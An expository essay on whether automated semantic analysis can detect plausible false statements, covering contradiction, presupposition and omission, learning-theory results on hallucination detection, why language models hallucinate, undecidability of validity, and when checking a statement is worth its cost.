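# Can semantic analysis detect plausible false statements, and why might a general intelligence accept them?

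## What counts as a fault in a text, and what semantic checking looks at

Semantic checking is the automated analysis of a text's meaning to find statements or reasoning steps that are wrong. A program or a person can easily detect some faults from the words alone, such as a bachelor who has a wife or a man who gives an interview after he has died. Other false statements and bad arguments read just as well as good ones. How far semantic analysis can detect these is a separate question from why a capable reasoner, human or machine, accepts them even when it has the knowledge to object.

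In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) discusses samples from GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a text with statistically likely words) that OpenAI had just announced. The samples passed as a science press release, a news story and a fantasy novel when she skimmed them, but didn't make sense when she read them closely. In the press release, scientists name a population of unicorns after its "distinctive horn", and in the next sentence the animals have four horns. In the fantasy sample, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a piece about a resurrected John F. Kennedy, researchers rebuild his brain using a sample from his upper chest. Some of her acquaintances found nothing odd in the samples even when they were looking for flaws.

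Constantin thought that effortful attention and explicit reasoning were generally beyond the machine learning of the day, and later models have made that judgment out of date. Her observation about readers does not depend on GPT-2. She knew when dusk falls, as everyone does, but she didn't apply that knowledge until she changed how she was reading. This is one person's introspection, not an experiment, but it distinguishes being able to reject a sentence from actually rejecting it, which are easy to confuse.

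### Truth, validity and what a sentence takes for granted

A statement is a sentence that is true or false, so "The Volga is longer than the Danube" is a statement and "Mind the step" is not. A statement is true if things are as it describes them. An argument consists of a conclusion and premises, which are statements that someone offers to support the conclusion. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Basic Logic Terminology*, only sentences can be true and only arguments can be valid.

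An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; therefore she owns a Saturn. A valid argument can have false premises, as in another of the article's examples: every toaster is made of gold; anything made of gold is a time-travel device; therefore every toaster is a time-travel device. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, so its conclusion is true as well. The article's example of a sound argument is that all tigers are mammals, no mammals are creatures with scales, and therefore no tigers are creatures with scales.

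Entailment is the same guarantee between two texts. For example, "Ana boiled three eggs" entails "Ana boiled some eggs". Philosophers often define the guarantee using possible worlds, saying that the second text is true in every possible world where the first is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* adds a caveat. If water is necessarily H2O, then "this is H2O" is true in every possible world where "this is water" is true, but the inference hardly looks like a matter of logic. People needed chemistry to discover that water is H2O, so a checker given only the meanings of words could not draw the inference.

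On the strict definition, two texts contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. For example, "The shop is open" contradicts "The shop is not open" if both describe the same shop at the same moment. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, found this too strict to be useful and counted two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. On their definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each might have sold the other a boat. This looser definition fits what people mean by a contradiction. It also makes contradiction depend on what is likely, and therefore on how the world usually works.

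A presupposition is something that a sentence or question takes for granted without asserting it. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The usual test is to negate the sentence and check which inferences still hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) uses the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies both that the knave did something illegal and that somebody stole the tarts. The negation, "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts", no longer implies that the knave did something illegal, but it still implies that somebody stole the tarts. The question "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" implies this too.

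Philosophers disagree about sentences whose presuppositions are false. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is simply false, because it claims in part that there is a king of France. P. F. Strawson held that such a sentence can be neither true nor false. If Strawson is right, a checker that must answer "true" or "false" has no correct answer to give.

### Six faults in seven sentences

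The following news item is invented, as are its port and its ferry company. The river and the currency are real.

> Kisrév is a Hungarian port on the Danube, the longest river in Europe. Its ferry runs every day of the year. Since Hungary adopted the euro, the ferry company has not raised its fares. In March the company hired a new captain, a bachelor whose wife runs the ticket office. Accidents at the landing stage fell by half in April, so the new captain has made the crossing safer. On Sundays the ferry stays at its mooring and residents drive round by the bridge. No passenger has died on the crossing in ten years.

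The item has six faults, each of a different kind, and the kinds differ in how much a checker must know to find them.

Least of all is needed for the clash of word meanings. A bachelor has no wife, and a dictionary is enough to show it.

A text can also contradict itself, for example by saying that a ferry runs every day of the year and, a few sentences later, that it is idle on Sundays. To catch this, a checker has to remember the first statement when it reaches the second, recognize that both are about the same ferry, and know that Sunday is a day. Other contradictions are much harder to detect. In one pair of texts from de Marneffe and colleagues, the first says that police defused rockets at a plant where about 100 people were working, and the second says that 100 people were injured. The reader sees the contradiction only after working out that defused rockets cannot go off.

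De Marneffe and colleagues divided contradictions into easy and hard types. The easy ones involve opposite words, negations, or mismatched numbers or dates, which a program can often find without understanding the whole sentence. The hard ones depend on sentence structure, subtle contrasts of wording, or knowledge of the world. Their program, now long out of date, found three of the five negation contradictions in a test set and one of the twelve that needed world knowledge. They also collected 131 contradictions from newswire, Wikipedia and similar sources, and a little over half were of the easy types. That share may make automatic checking look more promising than it is, since people can only collect the contradictions they notice.

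The item contains the false statement that the Danube is the longest river in Europe. It is the second longest, after the Volga. A checker can't find this error from the wording alone, because the sentence is consistent with everything around it and would be true if "Danube" were replaced with "Volga". The checker needs to know the fact or be able to look it up.

A checker may have the fact that Hungary has not adopted the euro and still miss the false presupposition. The sentence is about ferry fares, so a checker that tests only what sentences assert will look into the fares and nothing else. It has to unpack the clause that begins with "since" before it can use its information about currencies. Such clauses are one of many kinds of presupposition trigger, along with verbs like "know" and "stop", phrases like "the Prime Minister", and proper names. Almost any sentence of ordinary prose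 contains a trigger.

The invalid step joins two plausible statements. Accidents may well have halved, and the captain may well have made the crossing safer, but the second does not follow from the first. A case where the premise holds and the conclusion fails would reveal this. For example, if low water closed the landing stage for half of April, accidents could have halved without the captain making the crossing any safer.

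This fault comes late in the order because detecting it can require knowledge of the world. Logicians mostly hold that validity depends on form alone, which can be checked without such knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument that all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, and therefore the Earth is a basketball. Replacing the nouns with letters exposes the defect. But arguments in ordinary prose leave premises out. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" omits the premise that bachelors are unmarried, and nobody objects. The sentence about the captain omits the premise that nothing else changed in April. Judging whether the writer is entitled to that premise requires knowledge of ferries and accidents as well as logic.

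The last fault is omission. Suppose four of the company's crew drowned on the crossing in the same ten years. The item's closing sentence would still be true, but the item would mislead someone who wants to know whether the ferry is safe. Nothing in the text refers to the crew, so to find the omission a checker must know the accident record, guess what the reader wants to learn, and judge what a fair writer would have included.

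Analysis of literal meaning alone cannot detect what a statement implies in context. *What's That Supposed to Mean?* (De Marneffe, 2012) distinguishes what a sentence literally means from what people reliably infer from it in context. For example, someone who answers a lunch invitation with "I had a very large breakfast" has declined, though the words are only about breakfast. A true statement can therefore mislead. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he left some. If he took them all, the sentence is still true, and the speaker could add "in fact, he stole them all" without contradicting himself.

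### Conspicuous to whom

A fault is conspicuous if a local cue reveals it, which can be a clash of words, a nearby contradiction, or a breach of common knowledge. An inconspicuous fault has no such cue. The same fault can be conspicuous to one reader and not to another, because what is common knowledge in one group is specialist knowledge in another. A Hungarian reader would immediately notice the error in a claim that Hungary uses the euro, but a Chilean reader might not.

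The tiger argument is a better example because nobody put the error there on purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument as sound, which requires true premises, but one premise is that no mammals have scales, and pangolins are mammals with scales. Because the form is valid and the conclusion is true, a reader thinking about logic has no reason to question the premise. A zoologist would probably notice the error on the first reading.

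Novices are also handicapped by a tendency to blame themselves when they don't understand a text. *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader* (Baker, 1989) reviews a study that compared law professors and practising lawyers with proficient readers who held at least a master's degree but had no experience of law. Both groups reported their thoughts while reading a legal case, and the novices often blamed themselves rather than the text for their difficulties. Constantin describes the same habit from the reader's point of view and calls it "default to humility". A reader who can't follow a passage assumes that it is true and that she has missed something. Constantin recommends "default to null" instead, which means treating a passage one did not understand as a passage one has not read.

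Readers' interest in a subject also affects whether they notice faults. Constantin found GPT-2's sample on Spanish history absurd but its sample on video games unobjectionable, which she attributes to not caring about video games. Readers can miss an error even when they know the relevant fact. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) describes readers who don't notice when the Atlantic is called the largest ocean, but later show that they know it is the Pacific.

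### Checking truth and detecting faults

Truth-checking is deciding, when asked, whether a given statement is true. Fault detection is noticing, without being pointed to it, that a statement, assumption, step or omission is wrong. A system can be good at either task and bad at the other.

| Case | Example | Is the last statement true? | Is anything wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conclusion, bad argument | All mammals breathe air. Dogs breathe air. So dogs are mammals. | Yes | Yes: the step is invalid |
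| False conclusion, valid argument | All toasters are made of gold. All things made of gold are time-travel devices. So all toasters are time-travel devices. | No | Yes: the premises are false, but the step is fine |
| True statement, false presupposition | Hungary has not stopped using the euro. | Yes, on one reading | Yes: Hungary never started |
| Every sentence true, misleading by omission | No passenger has died in ten years. | Yes | Yes: four of the crew have |

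The entry about the euro needs its qualification. On Strawson's view, "Hungary has not stopped using the euro" has no truth value. But the sentence is true if "not" rejects all of "Hungary has stopped using the euro", including the presupposition that Hungary once used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of negation, and a careless or dishonest writer can defend the sentence on that reading.

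A checker that knew exactly which statements are true would therefore approve the last line in three of these four cases. Finding a flaw in an argument also doesn't justify rejecting its conclusion as false. In truth-checking, someone has already picked out the sentence to question, whereas in fault detection the checker gets a page that is mostly fine and has to decide what to question.

### Scoring a checker

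Three numbers describe how well a checker does. The hit rate is the share of faulty items it flags (computational linguists call this recall). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty.

The results of de Marneffe and colleagues show how the three measures are related. One of their test sets had 800 pairs of texts, of which 72 were contradictions. Their program had a hit rate of 19.4% and a precision of 23.0%, so it flagged 61 pairs, of which 14 were real contradictions and 47 were false alarms. The false-alarm rate was only about 6.5%, because 728 pairs were sound, but more than three quarters of the flags were wrong. The program could wrongly flag, for instance, a pair of texts about Nike in which profit grew by 32 percent and U.S. orders by 12 percent, because it detected that the numbers differed but not that they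 measured different things.

Precision depends on how common faults are, and a checker has no control over that. If $h$ is the hit rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of items that are faulty, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a much better checker has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a test where half the items are faulty, its precision is about 95%. In a careful reference work where 100 of 10,000 statements are wrong, the same checker flags 90 of the wrong ones and 495 of the right ones, so its precision drops to about 15%. A high score on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of how useful a checker will be on real documents, where most sentences are sound.

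A program can raise fewer false alarms by flagging less, but it then catches fewer real contradictions. De Marneffe and colleagues expected contradictions to be very rare in real use, so they had their program mark them conservatively, and it missed 58 of the 72.

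## What theory says about detecting false statements from text

Even a program that could find every contradiction in every text, without false alarms, would not flag the following biographical note, which is fictional.

> Ilse Brandner was born in Graz on 4 March 1911. She taught botany at a girls' school and wrote a short guide to the plants of Styria. She died in 1987.

The same note could exist in a world where all of this is true and in one where Brandner was born on 14 March and the writer misread her birth certificate. A checker that receives only the note must treat both worlds alike, so any verdict it gives on the birthday is wrong in one of them. A more capable checker would do no better, because nothing in the note distinguishes the two worlds.

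A consistent text is true in some possible world, so its consistency cannot show that it is true in ours. ("Possible" here means only that the meanings of the words allow it.)

Background knowledge helps by ruling out possible worlds. A checker that has the Graz birth register can correct the date if the register is right. Knowledge of what is likely helps too. If the note gave 1914 as the year Brandner published her guide, a checker could reject it because she would have been three, and a child that young is very unlikely to write a botany book. But a plausible false statement is often about as likely as the true one, as with birthdays of 4 March and 14 March, and then this knowledge doesn't help.

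Even a contradiction between sources doesn't show which one is wrong. If a second source gives 14 March, it follows only that at least one source is wrong. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, analysed a learner that receives only pairs of items with opposite labels and never finds out which item has which label. If the labels are "true" and "false", each pair is a contradiction in which exactly one side is right. (Ordinary contradictions are even less informative, since both sides may be wrong.) A world and its mirror image, in which every label is swapped, produce exactly the same pairs, so the learner can't distinguish them however many pairs it receives.

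Li and colleagues also describe two candidate worlds that have no truths in common. A single statement known to be true would show which world is real. But an opponent can pair the first truth of one world with the first truth of the other, then the second with the second, and so on forever. Every pair fits both worlds, because it contains one true statement and one false one whichever world is real.

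### Learning from true statements alone

A checker may have processed millions of true statements before it gets to Brandner's birthday. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues asked whether such experience could ever be enough to detect hallucinations, the plausible false statements that a language model produces. Their model adapts a theory of how a learner could work out a language from examples of its sentences, which E. Mark Gold began in 1967 and Dana Angluin developed in 1980.

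The model begins with an infinite list of statements. A "language" is the set of these statements that are true in some particular world. The detector has a list of candidate languages. One of them, $K$, contains the statements that are actually true, but the detector isn't told which one. An opponent reads out the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every member eventually appears. The generator is modeled as the set $G$ of statements it can produce, and the detector can check whether any given statement belongs to $G$ or to any given candidate.

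After each example, the detector must decide whether $G$ lies wholly inside $K$. It succeeds if, for every $K$, $G$ and order of the examples, its answers are all correct from some point on. It does not have to identify that point.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a list of candidate languages if and only if some learner can identify the language $K$, meaning that from some point on the learner always names $K$.

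A learner is easy to turn into a detector. The detector passes each example to the learner and treats the learner's current guess as the truth. At each step, it searches the list of statements, going one further than before, for any that the generator can produce but the guess excludes. Once the guess is right, the detector finds no such statement if the generator is truthful. If the generator is not truthful, the detector eventually reaches a false statement in $G$ and answers "outside" at every step from then on.

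The other direction, building a learner from a detector, is harder. The learner first discards any candidate that lacks one of the examples received so far. This eventually removes each candidate that leaves out a truth, but never one that contains all the truths and some falsehoods, because such a candidate contains every example. So the learner also runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating the candidate as if it were a generator. The detector eventually settles on "outside" for a candidate that is too large and on "inside" for $K$ itself. The learner names the first candidate on the list that passes both tests. Only finitely many candidates come before $K$, so eventually they have all failed for good, and the learner names $K$ from then on.

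This proof also explains why the problem is hard. True examples can show that a theory leaves out a true statement, but not that it includes a false one.

Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can overcome this problem. As Li and colleagues restate it, every candidate must have a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate contains in full. Here "smaller" means a proper subset, which has only members of the first candidate but not all of them. Once the learner has received a candidate's whole tell-tale, it can guess that candidate without the risk that the true one is smaller.

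### Gold's case

Gold's classic example of a list that fails the condition consists of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. Let the number $n$ stand for the statement "the ferry ran on day $n$". Each finite set describes a world where the ferry ran for a while and then closed for good, and the infinite set describes a world where it never closes. The generator claims that the ferry runs every day, which is true only in the infinite world.

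The opponent can defeat any detector by alternating between two tactics.

1. Read out 1 again and again until the detector answers "outside". If the detector never does so, the opponent just continues. The examples are then a complete account of the world {1}, where "outside" is the right answer and the detector never gives it.
2. Once the detector has answered "outside", read out new numbers in order, 2, 3, 4 and so on, until it answers "inside". If it never does so, the opponent again continues. The examples then cover every number, so "inside" is right and the detector never gives it.
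3. Once the detector has answered "inside", repeat the latest number until the answer is "outside" again, then go back to new numbers, and so on.

If the detector ever stops switching, it stops on the wrong answer. If it never stops, the opponent eventually reads out every number, so the infinite world is the true one, and the detector has answered "outside" infinitely often. It fails in both cases because, in Angluin's terms, the infinite set has no tell-tale. Any finite set of numbers has a largest member, say 40, and the smaller candidate {1, 2, …, 40} contains all of that finite set.

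A person with the same information would do no better than the detector, because nobody can tell from forty days of sailings alone whether the ferry will close.

### A plausible false statement in the paper itself

Karbasi and colleagues introduce their model with a different example. Candidate $L_i$ contains all the multiples of $i$, so $L_1$ is all the whole numbers, $L_2$ the even numbers, and $L_3$ the multiples of three. According to the paper, the first theorem and Angluin's condition together imply that no detector exists for this list.

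That claim appears to be false. The argument against it does not come from a published source, so readers should check each step, but it relies only on the paper's own definition of a tell-tale.

The only candidates that contain the number 6 are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and of 6. Each of these sets contains every multiple of 6, so none is a proper subset of $L_6$, and the single number 6 is a tell-tale for $L_6$. The same holds for any $i$. If $L_j$ contains $i$, then $i$ is a multiple of $j$, so every multiple of $i$ is also a multiple of $j$, and $L_j$ contains all of $L_i$. Every candidate therefore has a tell-tale, so Angluin's condition holds, and by the paper's own theorem a detector exists.

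The detector takes the greatest common divisor of the numbers received so far and guesses that the truth is the set of multiples of that number. Suppose the truth is the even numbers and the examples begin 12, 18, 12, 18, 4. The greatest common divisors are then 12, 6, 6, 6 and 2. The last guess is right, and no later example can change it, because all later examples are even. In any order, the number 2 must eventually appear, and the guess is right from then on.

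The paper illustrates the task with two generators. One outputs the multiples of 4, which are all even, and the other outputs the multiples of 3, not all of which are even. After the fourth example, the detector's guess is the multiples of 6. Since 4 is not a multiple of 6, it wrongly answers "outside" for the first generator. From the fifth example on, it answers correctly for both.

A remark in the paper's proof section may explain the slip. The remark is correct that discarding inconsistent candidates is not enough, because the set of all whole numbers is consistent with the examples whatever the truth is. But a learner can also choose among the remaining candidates, and here it can choose the smallest. The same policy fails in Gold's case because the smallest remaining candidate keeps growing forever in the infinite world.

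Neither theorem depends on the example, so the error doesn't affect them. But the example shows how a false statement can read like a true one. It uses the right notation, appears among correct results, and reaches a conclusion that fits the paper's other findings, which are mostly about impossibility. The definition that refutes it is in an appendix many pages later. Strictly speaking, the text contradicts itself, so a consistency checker could in principle find the error, but only by working through a small piece of number theory with no cue on the page to do so.

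Readers sometimes catch such errors. Evgenios Kornaropoulos pointed out an error in the proof of the paper's second theorem and helped correct it. The version with a note thanking him still contains the example about multiples.

### Adding labelled falsehoods

In the second theorem, the opponent instead gives the detector every statement, true or false, one by one and with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector then exists for every countable list of candidates (one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on).

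The proof uses a detector that answers "inside" until it receives a statement that is labeled "false" and that the generator can produce. From then on it answers "outside". If the generator can't produce false statements, the detector never switches and is never wrong. If it can, one of those statements eventually appears with its label, and the detector switches to "outside".

Negative examples make Gold's case easy too. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes his method for such lists, which is to guess the infinite set until a negative example arrives. Once the detector learns that the ferry did not run on day 41, only forty finite worlds remain possible.

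The paper presents the second theorem as support for training on expert feedback, and the theorem does show that labelled falsehoods can carry information that no number of true statements can. It shows less about detecting new falsehoods, because the detector in the proof only catches those that someone has already labelled. The detector ignores the candidates and looks up each labelled statement in the generator's output. It would pass the wrong date for Brandner's birth until an expert had marked that exact date as wrong.

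A method that identifies the whole language does generalise. Gold proved that a learner given correct labels can eventually identify the right language from any countable list of candidates by guessing the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Once that guess is right, it gives the correct verdict on every statement, including those no one has labelled. But the learner never finds out that its guess is right, and the true world has to be on its list from the start. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs, so this has to be measured in experiments on trained detectors.

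### Noise, deadlines and degrees of error

Both theorems assume that the examples contain no mistakes, and a single mistake can be enough to make a learner fail. Li and colleagues consider a list in which every candidate is missing exactly one item, a different one each time. Each candidate is like the set of true statements in a reference work that contains one false statement. If the examples are clean, the learner can guess that the false statement is the first one it has not yet seen, and it will eventually be right. But if the opponent can insert one false example, he can present every statement in the reference work, and this stream fits every candidate equally well. No learner can then work out which statement is false, and no detector can determine whether a generator that avoids only statement 1 is truthful.

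*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) reviews earlier work on milder kinds of noise. Some versions of Gold's model allow infinitely many wrong examples but limit how densely they occur, and others require each wrong example to be close to a correct one. Real training text fits neither description very well. Some of its errors are misconceptions that many writers repeat.

The requirement to be correct "from some point on" sets no deadline, so a detector may be wrong about everything for any finite time and still count as a success. The impossibility theorem rules out only permanent success on every possible stream. A detector that fails this test could still be right most of the time on ordinary documents. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold for examples drawn at random, so the theorem doesn't require a hostile opponent, though it does depend on the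 demand for permanent success.

The theoretical model also has no degrees of error, which may be its biggest departure from practice. A generator counts as "outside" whether one of the statements it can produce is false or all of them are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a language model that gives every string some positive probability, as is common, must produce false statements with positive probability. Such a language model therefore always counts as "outside", but a user wants to know how often it is wrong and which of its sentences are false.

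*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers degrees of error, but for generators, not detectors. It allows a generator to make infinitely many errors and limits only their rate. This makes it possible to generate some collections of languages that can't be generated with finitely many errors. The collections form a strict hierarchy according to the error rate they require, and no generator can handle those at the top at any error rate.

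### Writing true statements and judging them

In Gold's setting, judging statements can be harder than writing true ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) gives a generator that, for any countable list of infinite languages, produces only new true statements after seeing enough true examples. This holds even for lists on which identification is impossible, and detection is also impossible on those lists.

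Suppose now that the ferry has either run every day since some unknown opening day or has always run. A generator given the date of one sailing can keep naming later dates without ever being wrong. But no detector can determine whether a generator that lists a sailing on every day, past and future, is truthful, because any finite set of sailings is also consistent with the ferry having opened the day before the earliest of them.

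The cautious generator does this by saying very little. It never mentions the distant past, even though many statements about it may be true. A language model can't be so selective, because its training pushes it to reproduce the whole range of the text it learns from. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse a model under this pressure and find that writing valid statements is, in a sense, harder than recognising them, because a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors has to write errors.

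They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. A base model (a language model after the first stage of training) has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate $\text{err}$ is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ assigns to strings in $\mathcal{E}$.

To turn the model into a classifier, they count a string as "valid" when its probability under $\hat{p}$ is more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors. The test for this classifier is half valid strings, drawn from $p$, and half errors, drawn uniformly at random. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of test items that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

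$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta.$$

The last term measures calibration. Let $A$ be the set of strings the classifier counts as valid. The term is $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$, the gap between how often the model writes strings from $A$ and how often the training text contains them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training makes $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its score by scaling the probabilities of strings in $A$ up or down.

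The inequality takes only a few lines to prove. Each half of the test has weight one half, so

$$2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = p(\text{outside } A) + \frac{|A \cap \mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

Every error in $A$ has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, so the second term on the right is at most the probability that the model writes an error in $A$. The first term is at most $\delta$ plus the probability that the model writes a string outside $A$. Some of those strings are errors, and the rest are valid. Each valid one has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Adding these bounds gives $2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \text{err} + |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| + \delta$, which rearranges to the inequality.

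When a model answers questions, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test items and $\delta$ is 1%, at least 18% of its answers are wrong.

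The size of $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, which improves on the one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* by allowing for questions and for the answer "I don't know". The error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear just once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is approximate because it includes several corrections, the largest of which is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. This correction is nearly 12 percentage points with a million examples and about 1.5 with a hundred million, so the bound is only informative for large bodies of text.

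The inequality has limited implications for semantic checking, for two reasons. It covers only a classifier that applies a cut-off to the model's own probabilities, so it does not show how well a separate checker with access to a birth register would do. The test also mixes valid strings with an equal number of random errors, whereas the errors in a careful document are rare and persuasive.

The inequality also does not make errors inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would make no errors because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the system is very poorly calibrated, saying "I don't know" far more often than the training text does.

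If a model's probabilities are informative, a checker could flag statements to which the model gives low probability. This has some promise for birthdays, because a calibrated model with no information about Brandner spreads its probability over the whole year and so has low confidence in any one date. It works less well where the model has learned a misleading pattern. If nearly everyone called Brandner in the training text is Austrian, the model may state with high confidence that a Brandner from Chile was born in Austria. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) analyses this kind of failure for a broad class of regression models, which fit a numerical output to data. When the training data contain a strong but spurious correlation, these models make confident predictions even on cases that were not in the training data, and a detector that flags only low confidence lets those predictions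 through.

### Valid arguments and formal proofs

No algorithm can decide, for every argument in first-order logic, whether it is valid. First-order logic is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this limit independently in 1936. Unlike the difficulties discussed so far, it doesn't come from a lack of information about the world, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on what the world is like.

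The modern form of the proof uses computer programs. For any program, one can write a first-order argument whose premises describe how the program runs and whose conclusion is that it eventually stops. The argument is valid exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that decided validity would also decide which programs stop. No algorithm can do that. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that takes the text of any program, works out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

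The failure affects only invalid arguments. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that every valid first-order argument has a proof, so a computer that generates all possible proofs in order of length will eventually confirm any valid argument. If an argument is invalid, the search may run for ever, and the lack of a proof so far never shows that the argument is invalid.

Searching for counterexamples does not detect every invalid argument. Suppose everybody has somebody taller than them, and if one person is taller than a second, who is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. The argument concludes that somebody is taller than themselves. In any finite group that satisfies the premises, the conclusion is also true, because a chain of ever taller people must eventually return to someone already in it. A program could therefore test groups of every finite size and never find a counterexample.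 But the argument is invalid, because in an endless series of people, each taller than the one before, the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Checking a proof that someone has already written is quite another matter. In a formal proof each line is either a premise or the result of applying a listed rule to earlier lines:

1. Every ferry captain is a sailor. (Premise)
2. Ana is a ferry captain. (Premise)
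3. If Ana is a ferry captain, she is a sailor. (From 1, by putting "Ana" for "every")
4. Ana is a sailor. (From 2 and 3)

A program can check this by comparing strings of symbols. It needs no information about ferries, and it finishes in a time that depends on the length of the proof. The writer has already found the proof, which no algorithm can do in every case, so the program only has to confirm each step.

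However, someone has to translate the prose into formal lines before the mechanical check, and a mistake in the translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. The checker also doesn't test the premises, so the proof passes even if Ana has never been on a ferry.

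## When accepting an unchecked statement is reasonable

Anyone who doubts that Ana is a ferry captain can call the ferry company and ask, but hardly anyone would. Whether skipping the call is sensible depends on how often statements like this are false, how much harm a mistake would do, and how likely the call is to reveal the mistake.

Let $p$ be the share of such statements that are false, $h$ the hit rate of the check, $H$ the harm of accepting a false statement and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking pays when

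$$p \cdot h \cdot H > k.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the statements are false, accepting a false one costs €50, and a check costs 50 cents. A check that catches 80% of the false statements saves an average of 80 cents per statement (0.02 × 0.8 × €50), so it is worth making. A check that catches only 30% saves 30 cents, which is less than it costs, and the break-even point is a check that catches 50%.

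Checks tend to miss inconspicuous faults. A reasoner who weighs the effort of checking against its likely benefit will therefore let more of these faults through than obvious ones, although both kinds can be equally harmful.

A check that isn't worth making when little is at stake can become worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm. If the statement gives the dose of a medicine and a mistake would cost €5,000, even the poor check, which costs 50 cents, saves €30 on average. The same person can therefore reasonably accept a ferry time from a stranger without checking it, but look up a dose her own doctor gave her.

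### False alarms and opponents

The model leaves out the cost of rejecting true statements. If $f$ is the false-alarm rate and each false alarm costs $F$, checking pays only when

$$p \cdot h \cdot H > k + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot F.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the good check stops being worthwhile once a false alarm costs more than about €6.

People's real hit and false-alarm rates are far worse when they judge whether a speaker is lying. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a review of more than 200 studies in which people correctly judged 47% of lies (the hit rate) and 61% of truths, which makes the false-alarm rate 39%. If 2% of statements are lies, someone with these rates is right about 61% of the time, while someone who believes everything is right 98% of the time. These figures come mostly from experiments in which people had little except the speaker's manner to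 judge by. People do much better with access to evidence, but getting it takes effort.

The model also treats $p$ as fixed, but an opponent who knows that a reader never checks a certain kind of statement will put his falsehoods there. Once more than about 3.3% of the statements are false, the 30% check becomes worthwhile. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, argues that human societies deal with this problem more by deterrence than by detection, since parents, religions and most legal systems forbid lying. A liar who faces a heavy penalty may fear even a weak check. But penalties are much less effective against honest mistakes, because speakers don't know they are making them.

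Objecting can also have social drawbacks, and listeners often leave a false presupposition unchallenged to keep a conversation going. Language models do this too.

### Twenty steps

Small risks add up when a conclusion depends on many steps. If each of twenty steps is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

If each step in a chain of reasoning is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that 69 steps are all correct is just under a half. To be 95% sure of a chain of twenty steps, a reasoner needs each step to be about 99.7% reliable.

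The 82% is the chance that every step in the chain is sound. If a step fails, the conclusion may still be true, as when someone argues badly that dogs are mammals. The 82% also assumes that errors in different steps are independent. If all twenty steps rely on the same table of figures, and nothing else can go wrong, they may all be right or all be wrong together, in which case the chance is 99%. In the worst case, where no two errors ever occur in the same chain, it is 80%.

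Reports can lose reliability in the same way as they pass from person to person. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume recounts Archbishop John Tillotson's argument that the evidence for Christianity must have weakened as it passed from the apostles, who were eyewitnesses, to their disciples.

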